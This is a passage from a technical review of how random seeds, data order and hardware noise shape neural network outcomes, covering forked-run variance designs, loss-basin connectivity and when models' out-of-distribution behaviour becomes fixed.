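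Averaging over test items can hide even more, as it did for the language-model copies that had equal PIQA scores but gave different answers. Chang and colleagues compared models prompt by prompt and found that two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for different runs on the same text and 0.78 for runs on different text. The text therefore had very little influence on which prompts a model failed on, although it had a large influence on how often the model failed. A share computed for each prompt and then averaged could differ a lot from the share for the overall failure rate.

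### Which noise the children receive

The variance within parents and the total variance must come from the same kinds of noise. If the parents differ in their initial weights and data order, but the children of each parent differ only in their hardware arithmetic, the parents' share of the variance will be high because the children's runs lack most of the noise that usually acts late in training.

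Subtracting one source's contribution from the total variance doesn't give the contribution of the rest, because the contributions don't add up to the total. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained an image generator many times and scored it by FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. Besides the initial weights and the data order, its training has a third source of chance, random noise that the loss function adds at each step. The standard deviation between runs was 0.44 when everything varied, 0.34 when only the noise in the loss varied, 0.29 when only the initial weights varied and 0.22 when only the data order varied. The three separate variances sum to 129% of the total variance. This excess would be expected if the effect of one source depends on the others, although sampling error may contribute.

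With all three held constant, hardware noise still left the weights of most reruns 5% to 6% apart, but it moved the score by only 0.05, less than generating a new set of pictures from the same network did. Hardware noise mattered far more for jailbreaks. When Chang and colleagues pretrained a model twice from the same seed on the same kind of machine, the two runs' failure rates correlated at 0.85 across prompts, only slightly above the 0.81 between runs with different seeds. An experimenter therefore has to specify the behaviour before deciding which noise is harmless.

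### What it would cost

Suppose we train ten parents to the end and fork each of them at 2%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of training, with ten children per fork. A child forked at 2% still needs 98% of a run, one forked at 10% needs 90%, and so on. In units of one full run, the cost is

$$10 + 100\,(0.98 + 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25) = 348$$

This is feasible for a small image classifier. Each run by Madaan and colleagues took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds on 256 A100 graphics processors, which is 60 hours, or about 15,300 processor-hours. At that rate, the full design of 348 runs would take 5.3 million processor-hours, or almost two and a half years on the same 256 processors. Madaan and colleagues' 13 benchmarks took 28 processor-hours per model, so testing all 510 finished networks would take less computing than one more training run. Each pretraining run by Chang and colleagues, for a model with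 a billion weights, took about 745 processor-hours on the newer H200 processors. At that rate, the full design would take about 260,000 processor-hours, or six weeks on 256 H200s.

Other designs need fewer runs. A parent's own continuation is as good a sample as any child's, so nine extra children per fork are enough, and the total falls to 314 runs. Because the settled share equals the correlation between siblings, one extra child per fork is also enough if there are more parents. Fifty parents with one extra child at each fork would take 219 runs. For a property with a bell-shaped distribution and a true share of 0.64, the usual formula for such correlations gives this design a standard error of about 0.08, compared with 0.12 for ten parents with ten children each. However, this design can't tell you about individual parents, because two outcomes are too few to show whether a run was equally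 likely to go either way.

Results on simulation budgets also favour more parents. Goda (2016), in *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo*, describes an earlier unbiased estimator for which the best number of children stays bounded as the budget grows. Zhang and Chen find that, for the naive estimator, the number of parents should grow as the two-thirds power of the budget and the number of children as the one-third power. These results assume that every sample takes the same amount of compute. In training, adding a parent takes more compute than adding a child because the parent's early steps must also be run, though one parent can serve all five forks.

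Adding children or checkpoints to a few parent runs is no substitute for adding more parent runs. Liu and colleagues made 90 paired continuations of their language model, but all of them came from three training runs, and they call the comparisons descriptive rather than independent replications. With that many pairs, they can measure the variance within parents fairly well, but three parents provide very little information about the variance between parents.

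Runs without forks can give a lower limit on the settled share. We can correlate anything measured at step $t$, such as the current value of $B$, with the final value across runs. The square of that correlation can't exceed the settled share, because the measurement is only part of what the full state contains. But this limit may be far too low. Dufour and colleagues found that the ranking of their runs by score was only weakly related to the final ranking until about halfway through 2 million steps. The final ranking could have been undecided until then, or the networks' states could have determined it long before it showed in the scores.

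## Whether networks in the same basin generalize alike

Small image classifiers commit to a loss basin early in training, and it is tempting to conclude that their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is settled early too. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training fixes a network's loss basin early.
2. Networks in the same basin use the same mechanism, meaning that they rely on the same features of the input.
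3. Networks that use the same mechanism behave alike on inputs unlike the training data.
4. Therefore, training fixes a network's out-of-distribution behaviour early.

Forking experiments support the claim about the basin, at least for image classifiers. They don't support the claims that networks in the same basin share a mechanism and that networks with the same mechanism behave alike, because researchers normally measure the barrier on familiar data.

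### Two features that always agree

A linear model with two weights shows that the argument is not valid in general. The model computes

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Suppose the two features are always equal in training, $x_1 = x_2 = x$, and the target is $x$. In photographs, $x_1$ might stand for the shape of a cow and $x_2$ for the grass behind it. The loss on an example is $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2x^2$, which is zero whenever the weights add up to 1.

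The weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both give zero loss. So does every blend $(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ between them, because its weights also add up to 1. The two models therefore share a basin, but they rely on different features. On an input where the features differ, such as $(1,-1)$, one model outputs 1 and the other outputs $-1$.

Training noise cannot change which feature this model relies on. On every training example, the gradient is the same for both weights, so each step moves them by the same amount and their difference stays at its initial value $d_0$. The trained model therefore computes

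$$f(x) = \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + d_0\,\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}$$

whatever the batch size or data order. Its behaviour on separated features is fixed at initialization. The conclusion of the argument is true here, but not because of the basin, which is the same for every initialization and so reveals nothing about $d_0$.

A small change to the data makes the conclusion false as well. Let one training example in 10,000 be $(1,-1)$, with half of them labelled 1 (following the first feature) and half labelled $-1$ (following the second). If the model trains on one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.2, each of these rare examples changes $d = w_1 - w_2$ to $0.2d + 0.8c$, where $c$ is the label. As long as $d$ starts between $-1$ and 1, it always takes the sign of the latest rare label. The training loss is still convex, so no two runs ever have a barrier between them, but the last rare example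 determines which feature the finished model follows.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that any two solutions of a linear system can be blended, whatever mechanisms they use. But real networks are not linear, and in practice their basins might still separate one mechanism from another.

### Clusters of fine-tuned language models

The best-known evidence that networks in the same basin generalize alike comes from Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They studied copies of BERT fine-tuned on three text classification tasks. The main task was MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence implies another. For MNLI, they used 100 models that McCoy and colleagues had already fine-tuned. They fine-tuned another 100 themselves on QQP (judging whether two questions are duplicates)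 and 48 on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical).

All the copies started from one pretrained checkpoint, so the design resembles a fork at the end of pretraining. But it isn't a strict fork, because BERT needs a new output layer for each task. For MNLI and QQP, the seed determined both that layer's random initial weights and the data order. For CoLA, the copies started with the same output layer and differed only in data order.

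To compare two models, Juneja and colleagues used the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any part of the line between them:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{\theta,\,\theta' \text{ on the line}} \mathrm{BH}(\theta,\theta')$$

Here $\mathrm{BH}$ is the ordinary loss barrier, measured against the weighted average of the endpoints. The convexity gap differs from this barrier when blends have lower loss than the endpoints. If the loss dips by 0.3 on each side of the midpoint but returns to the endpoints' level in the middle, the ordinary barrier is zero and the convexity gap is 0.3. Juneja and colleagues computed the gap from 11 evenly spaced points on each line, using 512 examples of ordinary validation data, and sorted the models into two clusters by these gaps.

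They then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For MNLI, these came from the HANS collection. In one part of HANS, both sentences contain the same words but the first does not imply the second, as with "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that ignores word order gets such pairs wrong.

| Task | Test | Larger cluster, mean (standard deviation) | Smaller cluster, mean (standard deviation) |
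|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary validation data, accuracy | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| MNLI | HANS word overlap, accuracy | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |
| QQP | Ordinary validation data, F1 score | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| QQP | Questions with reordered words, F1 score | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA | Ordinary data, correlation with labels | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one model) |
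| CoLA | Sentences from other sources, correlation with labels | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one model) |

On MNLI, the smaller cluster contained 12 of the 100 models and behaved like a bag-of-words model. The larger cluster was more sensitive to syntax, but it also used a shortcut. Its models tended to predict that a sentence implies any phrase that forms a grammatical unit within it, for example that "If the dog barked, the cat ran" implies "The dog barked". The smaller cluster did better on pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, probably because its models were less sensitive to grammatical structure.

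Models in different basins behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs, but the argument from basins to behaviour also depends on models in the same basin behaving alike. The MNLI evidence for that is much weaker. Within the larger cluster, accuracy on the word-overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 11 points, more than half the 20.5-point gap between the clusters. Given the cluster sizes of 88 and 12 models, these figures imply that cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in accuracy, and differences within clusters account for the rest. Even in the larger cluster, average accuracy was 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so most of these models were still misled by shared words.

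Blends of models from the smaller cluster also had clearly lower loss on the word-overlap pairs than the models themselves. The basin therefore contains networks that handle these pairs better than the ones fine-tuning produced, although accuracy did not always improve with the lower loss.

### How far the clusters explain behaviour

The clusters also differ on ordinary data, so they might simply separate better models from worse ones. The gap between the clusters' means, in units of the larger cluster's standard deviation, is 2.5 on ordinary MNLI data and 1.9 on the word-overlap pairs. For QQP, the gaps are 7.0 and 2.4. By this measure, a network's basin predicts its performance on familiar inputs at least as well as on unfamiliar ones.

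Juneja and colleagues reply that the bag-of-words models overlap less with the others on HANS, where all 12 are at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean, compared with 1.0 on ordinary data. They also note that models avoiding the grammatical shortcut tend to do worse on ordinary data, which would be odd if the clusters reflected only overall quality. This is a fair argument for MNLI, but for QQP they concede that ordinary performance predicts the convexity gap better and that the reordered questions may not capture the real difference between the basins.

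The strength of the correlation also depends on the measure used for clustering. When the researchers used the ordinary barrier, a model's position relative to the two clusters correlated with its word-overlap accuracy at only $-0.49$. With the convexity gap, the correlation was stronger, at $-0.65$, even with half as many examples. Plain distance between the weights also separated the clusters well, and the researchers think distance may matter more for behaviour than the barrier does.

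Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but did not form clear clusters. The clusters also faded in BERT when the researchers trained the new output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. Training that layer alone is a convex problem, so all runs should then start full fine-tuning from nearly the same point. This suggests that the output layer's random initialization helped determine the basin, but the procedure also changes how fine-tuning alters the earlier layers. In CoLA, where every copy had the same initial output layer, a single model among 48 accounted for all the large gaps. One exception is too few to show how data order affects the basin.

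The clusters also don't establish that BERT's basins remain separate after alignment. The researchers tried weight matching within each attention head, but it left the neurons in their original order. As with the forked ResNets, this result doesn't rule out a better alignment, especially one that uses the wider symmetries of transformers.

### Predicting the cluster during fine-tuning

Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the boundary of the smaller cluster sometimes moved towards the larger one, while models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. Longer fine-tuning would therefore not have brought all the models into one cluster.

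The researchers suggest that measuring a model early in training could show which shortcut it will end up using. This is plausible for models near the centre of a cluster, but they did not test it as a forecast. To do so, they would need to assign models to clusters partway through training, predict how each finished model behaves, and count the errors, reporting models near the cluster boundary separately. They would also need many runs for comparison, because the convexity gap is measured between pairs of models.

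*Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity*, a student project by Thaman, followed up this work with BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa. The convexity gap between two copies shrank during fine-tuning in every case. Two seeds per model are too few to show whether clusters form, and Thaman did not test out-of-distribution behaviour. The measurements are also doubtful. Thaman's "improved" convexity gap is the largest convexity gap on any part of the line. By definition this equals the original gap, but the reported changes in the two differ.

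### What counts as the same mechanism

Lubana and colleagues give "mechanism" a precise definition. They assume that a set of independent attributes, such as an object's shape and its background, generates each picture. An intervention replaces one attribute with a random value and leaves the others alone. A network ignores an attribute if this replacement does not change its average loss, so the set of attributes it ignores is

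$$\mathcal{I}(\theta) = \big\{\, i : \mathbb{E}_a\big[L(\theta; D_{i \leftarrow a})\big] = L(\theta; D) \,\big\}$$

where $D_{i\leftarrow a}$ is the dataset with attribute $i$ set to $a$. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they ignore the same attributes.

Under this definition, mechanistically similar networks generalize alike partly by construction. If a new environment changes only the background and two networks both ignore backgrounds, neither will do worse there. But the definition doesn't include how strongly a network relies on the attributes it uses. In the two-feature model, networks with weights $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ both use both features, so they count as mechanistically similar even though they output $0.8$ and $-0.8$ on the input $(1,-1)$.

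A stricter definition of similar mechanisms could require networks to give the same output after every intervention. Similar mechanisms would then guarantee similar behaviour under those interventions, but the argument would still have a gap, because it would be harder to show that networks in one basin have similar mechanisms.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two solutions cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for the network's symmetries, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. Symmetries must be allowed for because two solutions that compute the same function can have a barrier between them, as in the network $abx$. Equivalently, the conjecture is that networks with the same mechanism can be linearly connected after allowing for symmetries. Inferring similar behaviour from a shared basin requires the converse, that connected networks have the same mechanism, and the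 two-feature model is a counterexample. Barez and colleagues likewise caution that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee the same mechanisms.

### Pictures with an artificial cue

To test the conjecture, Lubana and colleagues added easy clues to standard image datasets. In CIFAR-10, they drew a three-by-three-pixel box whose position indicated the class. In CIFAR-100, the box's colour and position together indicated the class. For a third dataset, they attached a picture of clothing to each CIFAR-10 image, using one kind of clothing for each class. They could then remove the clue, randomize it, or keep it and swap the underlying image.

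They trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 classifiers with and without the clues. Networks trained with a reliable clue depended on it, and networks trained without one ignored it. They found simple curved paths of low loss between the two kinds of network but no straight ones, even after permutation alignment. This was not a forking experiment, because the networks were trained on different data, and the clue made their mechanisms differ more than training noise might.

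In a further experiment, which is closer to a fork, the researchers took networks trained with the box and trained them for another 100 epochs on pictures without it. At small and medium learning rates, the networks before and after this fine-tuning were usually linearly connected on pictures with the box, and they responded similarly when the box or the picture changed. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network ignored the box. When all the original training pictures had contained the box, a barrier appeared at every learning rate, because those networks had learned nothing from the pictures themselves and had to develop a new mechanism.

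In these cases, connected networks had similar mechanisms and disconnected ones did not, as would have to be true for a shared basin to predict similar behaviour. But the evidence compares a parent network with its continuation rather than two siblings, and it involves clues that are much easier to learn than the rest of the picture.

The difference in difficulty matters for the theory. In an appendix, Lubana and colleagues analyse a network that averages the outputs of one hidden layer of ReLU units. As the weights move in a straight line from one solution to another, each unit's output on a given input either changes linearly or bends upward where the unit switches on or off. For the network to give the correct output all along the line, the average can't bend, so no unit can switch. Two linearly connected solutions must therefore both activate the same units on any given training example.

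They then argue that networks relying on features of different complexity cannot have matching active units, and so cannot be connected. A feature's complexity here is the number of cuts needed to separate the classes using it. The researchers present this result as confirming their conjecture in a simplified setting, but it supports the converse, at least for features of unequal complexity. This makes it more useful than the conjecture itself for arguing from basins to behaviour.

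### Leaving the basin on purpose

Lubana and colleagues also developed connectivity-based fine-tuning, which pushes a network out of its basin in order to change its mechanism. Let $\theta_C$ be a network that relies on the clue, $D_C$ the data with the clue and $D_N$ a small set of data without it. The method minimizes

$$L(\theta; D_N) + \mathbb{E}_t\big|\beta - L(\theta_t; D_C)\big| + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| \bar r_k(D_C) - \bar r_k(D_N) \big\|^2$$

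The term with $\theta_t$, a random blend of $\theta$ and $\theta_C$, raises the loss on the line between the two networks towards $\beta = 1$, which creates a barrier. For each of the $K$ classes, the last term brings the network's average internal features, $\bar r_k$, for pictures with the clue closer to those for pictures without it.

The table gives test accuracy for networks trained on pictures of which 60% contained the box, then fine-tuned on 2,500 pictures without it. A network that ignores the box should be as accurate when the box is in a random position as when there is no box. When the picture is swapped, the network's prediction should match the box's class only by chance, which is 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

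| Fine-tuning method | CIFAR-10, no box | CIFAR-10, random box | CIFAR-10, swapped picture | CIFAR-100, no box | CIFAR-100, random box | CIFAR-100, swapped picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% | 44.4% | 12.8% | 85.3% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% | 42.7% | 36.4% | 14.6% |
| Without the barrier part | 75.8% | 69.3% | 24.4% | 44.7% | 17.5% | 81.6% |
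| Without the feature part | 73.4% | 68.8% | 14.2% | 43.2% | 36.5% | 12.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-100 depended on creating the barrier, while matching the features was enough for most of it on CIFAR-10. Unlike the ordinary fine-tuning in this comparison, connectivity-based fine-tuning also uses pictures with the box, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data.

A barrier does not determine which new mechanism the network adopts. At the same 60% setting, fine-tuning without the feature part on the collection with clothing pictures produced networks that scored 74% on pictures with no clue but only 42% on pictures with a random clue. Lubana and colleagues explain that the network can create a barrier by learning to associate the clue with the wrong answers. Even with the full method, when 90% of the CIFAR-100 training pictures had contained the box, the fine-tuned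 network still followed the box on 46% of swapped pictures.

### Later evidence from connected networks

No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to replicate either paper directly. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites the language-model clusters and derives new cases in which linear connectivity fails, but it is theoretical and does not retest the link between connectivity and behaviour. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found large differences in generalization between language models pretrained with different seeds, but did not measure the barriers between them.

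Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) ran the closest recent test in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*. They trained two copies of a network from the same initial weights on separate halves of CIFAR-10, under conditions that left the copies linearly connected. They compared groups of networks taken from the line between the copies with groups trained from different initial weights. Two ResNets from the same line gave the same wrong answer on 19.7% of ordinary test images, compared with 10.5% for two ResNets trained from different initial weights.

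Part of this difference arises because connected networks were more often wrong together. Even among pictures that both networks got wrong, however, the connected ResNets chose the same wrong label about 81% of the time and the others about 56%. For VGG networks, the shares were about 82% and 60%. Networks in one basin therefore make more similar mistakes, but they still choose different labels for roughly a fifth of the pictures they both get wrong. The comparison may exaggerate how similar separately trained siblings are, because it includes blends of the same two copies. The test pictures also resembled the training pictures.

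Hepburn and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on satellite images taken in different bands of light. The loss barriers between them were very small, yet some blends were up to 15% less accurate than the networks they combined. A low loss barrier can therefore coexist with a substantial drop in accuracy.

### What would make the inference valid

The argument from basins to behaviour would hold if all the low-loss networks in a basin gave the same outputs on the unfamiliar inputs in question. For this, the training data must penalize every change of weights that alters those outputs. In the two-feature model, we could add examples in which the features separate and the label always follows the first feature. If such examples make up a share $\rho$ of the data and all features are 1 or $-1$, the average loss is

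$$(1-\rho)(w_1+w_2-1)^2 + \rho\,(w_1-w_2-1)^2$$

The only perfect solution is now $(1,0)$. But with $\rho = 0.001$, a model that relies entirely on the second feature has a loss of only 0.004 and could easily pass as a good solution. So the training data must contain separated features often enough for the difference to show clearly in the loss.

Lubana and colleagues' theory suggests assuming instead that the usable features all differ in complexity. Connected networks would then have to rely on the same feature. The two-feature model violates this assumption because its features are equally simple. The researchers expect such cases to be rare in practice, since gradient descent tends to use all equally simple features at once. This happens in the two-feature model if both weights start at zero, which always leads to $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the weights start unequal, the difference remains unless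 something else, such as weight decay, removes it. If every run does end at $(0.5, 0.5)$, they all behave the same way, so there is no choice for training to fix early.

Another remedy is to require a low barrier on the altered data as well. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically connected if both networks and all their blends have low loss on every altered dataset. This rules out the pair $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. However, the researcher needs the unfamiliar inputs in advance, and could then use them to test the networks' behaviour directly.

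Forked runs need a weaker assumption, because only the siblings have to agree, not every network in the basin. Siblings will agree if the noise after the fork doesn't move the weights in directions that affect the behaviour being tested. This condition holds exactly in the original two-feature model, where training noise never changes $w_1 - w_2$. It fails when rare examples with contradictory labels keep changing that difference. There is no general reason to expect it to hold in real networks. Even siblings from a stable fork can finish far apart in weight space, so their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs could differ considerably while the barrier between them stays near zero.

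## When behaviour outside the training data becomes fixed

Two networks can be in the same loss basin and still treat unfamiliar inputs differently, so researchers have to measure this behaviour directly to find when it becomes fixed. This is simplest in tasks where two rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers on some inputs outside it. A network's answers on those inputs show which rule it follows.

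### Two rules that fit the same data

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into yes-or-no questions. For example, "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" A network can get this right with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or with a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and the linear rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions never included sentences for which the two rules give different questions. On a test of only such sentences, a network scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear one.

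The networks also had to copy some statements unchanged, and the researchers varied which statements these were. In a centre-embedded statement, such as the one about the barking dog, a clause interrupts the main clause. When the copying task had no centre-embedded statements, none of the networks trained from the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When it had only centre-embedded statements, the networks strongly favoured that rule. Data without these statements therefore ruled out the hierarchical outcome for every run, which is convergence in the sense defined earlier. Forking such a run would not show when during training the outcome became fixed.

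Chance mattered more when the copying task mixed the two kinds of statement. With some mixtures, certain seeds ended with the hierarchical rule and others with the linear rule, although all did equally well on familiar sentences. Many runs settled on neither, and their accuracy on the disputed sentences swung up and down throughout training. To measure these swings, Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and computed the total variation,

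$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \big|A_t - A_{t-1}\big|$$

where $A_t$ is the accuracy on the disputed sentences at checkpoint $t$ and $|T|$ is the number of checkpoints. On the question task, every run with low total variation finished at 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture. The less stable a run was, the less consistently the finished network applied either rule.

The researchers also varied the number of distinct grammatical structures among the centre-embedded statements, while keeping the number of statements constant. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks followed no general rule and failed on structures they hadn't seen. With five to 20, accuracy on the disputed sentences oscillated. With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. Stable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can therefore come from memorisation as well as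 from a rule.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, set up a similar choice between two rules by training a network to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Under a counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. The string "(())" satisfies both rules, "(((" satisfies neither, and "())(" satisfies only the counting rule. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither.

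The researchers trained 270 networks in 18 configurations that differed in depth, number of attention heads and weight decay. For each configuration, they combined five seeds for the initial weights with three for the data order. All the networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the disputed strings, most fell into one of two groups, one for each rule. Networks with a single layer never learned the nesting rule, so their architecture had excluded one of the outcomes from the start.

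A third, smaller group of networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, judged the disputed strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it misjudges half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on inputs like their training data. Other one-layer networks often went through a phase in which their accuracy on the disputed strings matched the shortcut's, then ended up counting.

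### What separate seeds show about timing

Like other comparisons of separate runs, these experiments show that the final rule can vary between runs, but not when it becomes fixed within a run. A network might follow the hierarchical rule at both step 150,000 and step 300,000, but testing whether noise after step 150,000 could have changed the rule would require training several copies from that step.

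Total variation doesn't show when a run's rule becomes fixed either. Qin and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, which gives about 150 checkpoints. A run whose accuracy rises once from 0% to 100% has a total variation of about $1/150$, or 0.007, whether the rise happens at step 10,000 or 290,000. Both runs would count as very stable, although the second changed its rule near the end of training.

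If a run oscillates, its copies might all keep oscillating. Their failure to settle on a rule would then be fixed, but each copy's final accuracy would still depend on where in an oscillation training stopped. An experimenter would need to compare the copies' behaviour over their last several checkpoints as well as their final scores.

Li and colleagues' crossed seeds include forks at step 0, because they trained networks with the same initial weights on three different data orders. They made no later forks, but one of their experiments suggests why later noise might still matter. They looked for attention heads that tracked whether brackets were properly nested on familiar strings. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on disputed strings, so the heads helped predict untested behaviour. When the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, accuracy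 on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on disputed strings changed substantially, falling in networks with one type of these heads and rising in networks with another.

So a large internal change can alter a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs while hardly affecting its training loss. If training noise can cause similar changes, the loss would do little to prevent them. But the intervention was much cruder than training noise, and it doesn't show that noise has this effect.

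### Pretrained models as parents

The end of pretraining is a convenient point to fork a language model. The pretrained model is the parent, and copies fine-tuned with different seeds are the children. Yang and Park used this design with an invented task that makes unfamiliar inputs easy to define.

Their models learned about 5,175 cities, each identified only by a number. The pretraining text stated geometric facts, such as the distance between two cities, but never gave any city's coordinates. The researchers pretrained 278 small transformers for 656,000 steps each, with a seed that set both the initial weights and the data order. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The generalization test mixed cities from both groups and counted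 answers within 10 degrees as correct.

All 278 models finished pretraining with losses within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed-group test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Guessing gives 0.06, and always giving the most common angle gives 0.10. Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization, because models that had never seen the two groups together during pretraining could score up to 0.20. By this standard, 216 models failed. Their failure was hard to see on familiar inputs, since the median model answered 89% of within-group questions correctly after fine-tuning.

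To compare the two sources of chance, the researchers fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models again, using fourteen different data orders for each.

| Pretrained model | Lowest score | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Good | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| Borderline, first | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| Borderline, second | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
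| Borderline, third | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| Poor, first | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Poor, second | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

Only the borderline models were sensitive to the fine-tuning seed. The third one usually failed but occasionally scored almost as high as a good model. Whether the models that weren't borderline would generalize was already settled when fine-tuning began.

The pretraining seed accounts for 89.9% of the variance in this table, but this figure is inflated because the researchers chose the seven models to cover the whole range of scores. When they repeated the comparison with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share fell to 73.6%, which is the settled share at the end of pretraining. This figure also needs caution because most of the 278 models failed the test, so some of the variance between parents must come from differences among models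 that all did badly. Those differences matter less than the difference between failing and generalizing.

Each score is also the highest that the model reached during fine-tuning. Yang and Park followed two good models to the end of fine-tuning, and they finished at 0.25 to 0.27, below their earlier peaks. So the comparison shows how well a pretrained model can generalize at its best during fine-tuning, and the finished model may generalize less well.

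### Three points along pretraining

A fork at the end of pretraining shows how much of the outcome is fixed by then, but not when it became fixed. Two further experiments by Yang and Park narrow down the timing.

In one experiment, they took the initial weights and data orders of ten models and trained a new model for each of the 90 other combinations. This is equivalent to forking at step 0, with ten children for each set of initial weights. The initial weights of successful models did not tend to do well with other data orders, which they should have if the initial weights decided the outcome. A model's original score had a correlation of $-0.12$ with the average score of its initial weights under the other nine orders, and 0.02 with the average score of its data order under the other nine sets of weights. The initial weights of the best of the ten models averaged only 0.15 when combined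 with other data orders.

These results suggest that little was settled at step 0, although ten sets of initial weights are too few to rule out that the initial weights have a modest influence. They also show that a lucky data order can't be reused, because its effect depends on the weights it is applied to.

In the other experiment, Yang and Park took 266 runs and went back to the first checkpoint in each at which the loss on held-out text reached a chosen value. They fine-tuned each checkpoint once, for half the usual time. The scores already ranged from 0.078 to 0.453, and their correlation with the scores from the end of pretraining was 0.84. The square of this correlation, about 0.71, is a lower limit on the settled share, as with any measurement taken partway through. All these models used the same fine-tuning order, so this figure leaves out the noise from fine-tuning and isn't directly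 comparable with 0.74.

Most of the variation between models therefore became fixed after the first step and before the loss reached that value. This interval is wide, because even the fastest runs took 230,000 steps to reach that loss, about 35% of pretraining, and the slowest reached it only at the end. For the slowest runs, the "earlier" checkpoint was almost at the end of pretraining, which must raise the correlation. Pictures of the models' internal maps of the cities suggest that the variation became fixed earlier, because the maps looked different between seeds early in pretraining and kept their differences. But the researchers offer these pictures only as an illustration, and no simple geometric measure of the maps predicted the scores well.

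An outcome can also be settled long before anyone can detect it in the model. The 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss included only two of the 15 that later generalized well, about as many as a random choice would give. A more direct test fitted a simple linear readout to each pretrained model's internal activity and measured how well it recovered the correct angle. The 27 models that did best on this test still included only seven of the 15.

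### Transplanting a representation

The correlations leave open what the successful models had acquired during pretraining. Yang and Park suspected their representation of the cities, the pattern of internal activity that stands for each city. To test this, they copied one model's representation into another. They trained the recipient further on ordinary pretraining text while adding the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RD}}(\theta) = \big\| h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}}) \big\|^2$$

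where $h_5(x;\theta)$ is the activity after the fifth of six layers for text $x$, and the teacher is a model that generalized well. They then fine-tuned the recipient as usual, with this loss still in place. For comparison, they used ordinary distillation, which trains the recipient to match the teacher's predictions and ignores its internal activity.

| Training before and during fine-tuning | First poor model | Second poor model | Model pretrained on separate groups |
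|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Copying the teacher's predictions | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.320 |

Copying the teacher's predictions brought the recipients' outputs closer to the teacher's but did not improve their generalization. Copying its representation improved generalization in both poor models and in a model whose pretraining text had never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. Pulling a recipient towards its own earlier representation did not improve generalization, which rules out the explanation that the additional loss helped by steadying fine-tuning. The representation is therefore a cause of the difference between seeds.

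Adding the missing relations between the two groups after pretraining did not repair models like the one in the last column, and none of 25 runs passed the 0.205 threshold. The standard pretraining mixture had included the same kind of data, and models trained from some seeds learned a single map from it. So the effect of these data depended on when the model was trained on them.

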